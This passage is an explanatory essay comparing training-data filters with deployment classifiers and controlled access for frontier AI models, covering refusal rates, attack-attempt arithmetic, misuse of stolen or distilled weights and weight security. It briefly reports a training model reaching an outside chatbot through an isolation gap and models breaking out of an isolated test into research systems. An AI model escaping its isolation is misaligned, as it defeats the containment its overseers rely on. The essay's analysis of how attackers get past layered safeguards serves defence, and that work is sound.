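An incident in September illustrates the purpose of the layers. A model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

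OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without other layers of protection, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's test of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. An attacker would need 34 independent attempts for a 95% chance of success, up from six. If classifiers independently stopped 95% of what got through, the attacker would need about 700 attempts.

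In practice, layers are not fully independent, since a prompt that gets past one may get past the next, so it helps if they work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks.

Data filtering is not one of the four layers, although OpenAI mentions that changes to pretraining contributed to Astra's better behaviour.

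### Five points of comparison

The table sets both deployment filters beside a data filter of the kind in the earlier cases.

| | Data filter | Stable Diffusion's checker | Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users remove it? | No, but with open weights they can train the missing material back in | Yes, by leaving out one step of the program | No, though some attacks get past them |
| Can the developer update it after release? | Only by training again, and old copies stay as they are | Only for users who install the update | Yes, for all users at once |
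| Can it tell a doctor from an attacker? | No | No | Not from the request alone |
| What does it cost harmless use? | Everyone loses some knowledge or variety | Some harmless pictures come out black | Some users get a weaker model's answer |
| Does it reduce harm from the dataset itself? | Yes, if it runs before the dataset is published | No | No |

Doctors and attackers are hard to tell apart because they may ask for the same thing. Anthropic's examples are live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. An attacker can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research. A better classifier can distinguish a patient's question from a virologist's, as the August update did, but no classifier can determine a virologist's intent from the question.

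A hosted service can also use information about its users. OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and under its *Usage policies* (2026), people who get around its safeguards may lose access. Such measures reduce users' privacy. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of Fable's class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to help detect attacks that extend over many requests. It says it will not train new models on this data.

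OpenAI concedes that its checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to security. Users can at least see these interruptions, and the developer can reduce them later, but the damage from a data filter is harder to notice. For example, someone who asked a filtered image generator for a picture of a mother would not have guessed that the filter had made her look older.

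Deployment filters can block a model's outputs, but they don't remove people's images or personal details from the training data. The links in LAION-5B still led to abuse images of real children, even though Stable Diffusion's safety checker could black out a generated picture that resembled one. A filter on a server could stop a model from repeating someone's telephone number, but the number would remain in the training data and in every copy of it.

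### Keeping the knowledge and controlling access

A data filter affects every user, so HIV researchers using a filtered protein model lose the same predictions as someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. A company that hosts its model can instead leave the knowledge in and decide who may use it. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5, but Anthropic lifts the hacking safeguards for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists the model with the biology safeguards off and the hacking safeguards still on. OpenAI has similar arrangements, called Daybreak for computer security and Rosalind for the life sciences.

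The benefits could be large. Anthropic used Mythos 5 to find what it considers strong drug candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. If Jerry Wei is right that an effective filter would have to remove a great deal of biology and chemistry, it would probably remove much of this ability too. Security work depends even more on controlled access, since attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

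Controlled access has its own weaknesses. The company must decide whom to trust, and a student or a small foreign laboratory will find it harder to qualify than a large American firm. When the US government began to relax its June order, it first restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. A trusted user's account can also be stolen, or the user may prove untrustworthy.

A more serious objection is that the filter does not protect a stolen model. A thief with the weights would have all the knowledge the company left in the model, without the classifiers, and could probably fine-tune away the refusals. Distillation is a slower route to a similar result. Anthropic warns that others could copy near-frontier abilities from Fable and release them without suitable safeguards. Its classifiers give some protection against distillation, because an outsider cannot copy answers that the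 filter has blocked.

The argument for hosted filters therefore assumes that the company can keep its weights secure. For Astra, OpenAI has added stricter isolation and encrypts saved copies of the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge whether this is enough against a determined government. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test and into part of the company's research systems, which suggests that even a leading developer can misjudge its defences.

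Data filtering would reduce what a thief gains, but perhaps not by much. A group able to steal a leading model's weights could probably also afford to collect the missing material and train the model on it. Filtering would be a greater obstacle if the stolen weights later leaked to the public, because many who downloaded them would lack both the money and the skill to do this.

Roland and colleagues' removable modules might offer a compromise. A company could store the virology module separately, under tighter security, and connect it only for approved users. Someone who stole the main model would get roughly what a filtered model contains. However, the method is still experimental, and a thief who reached the servers while the module was connected could take both.
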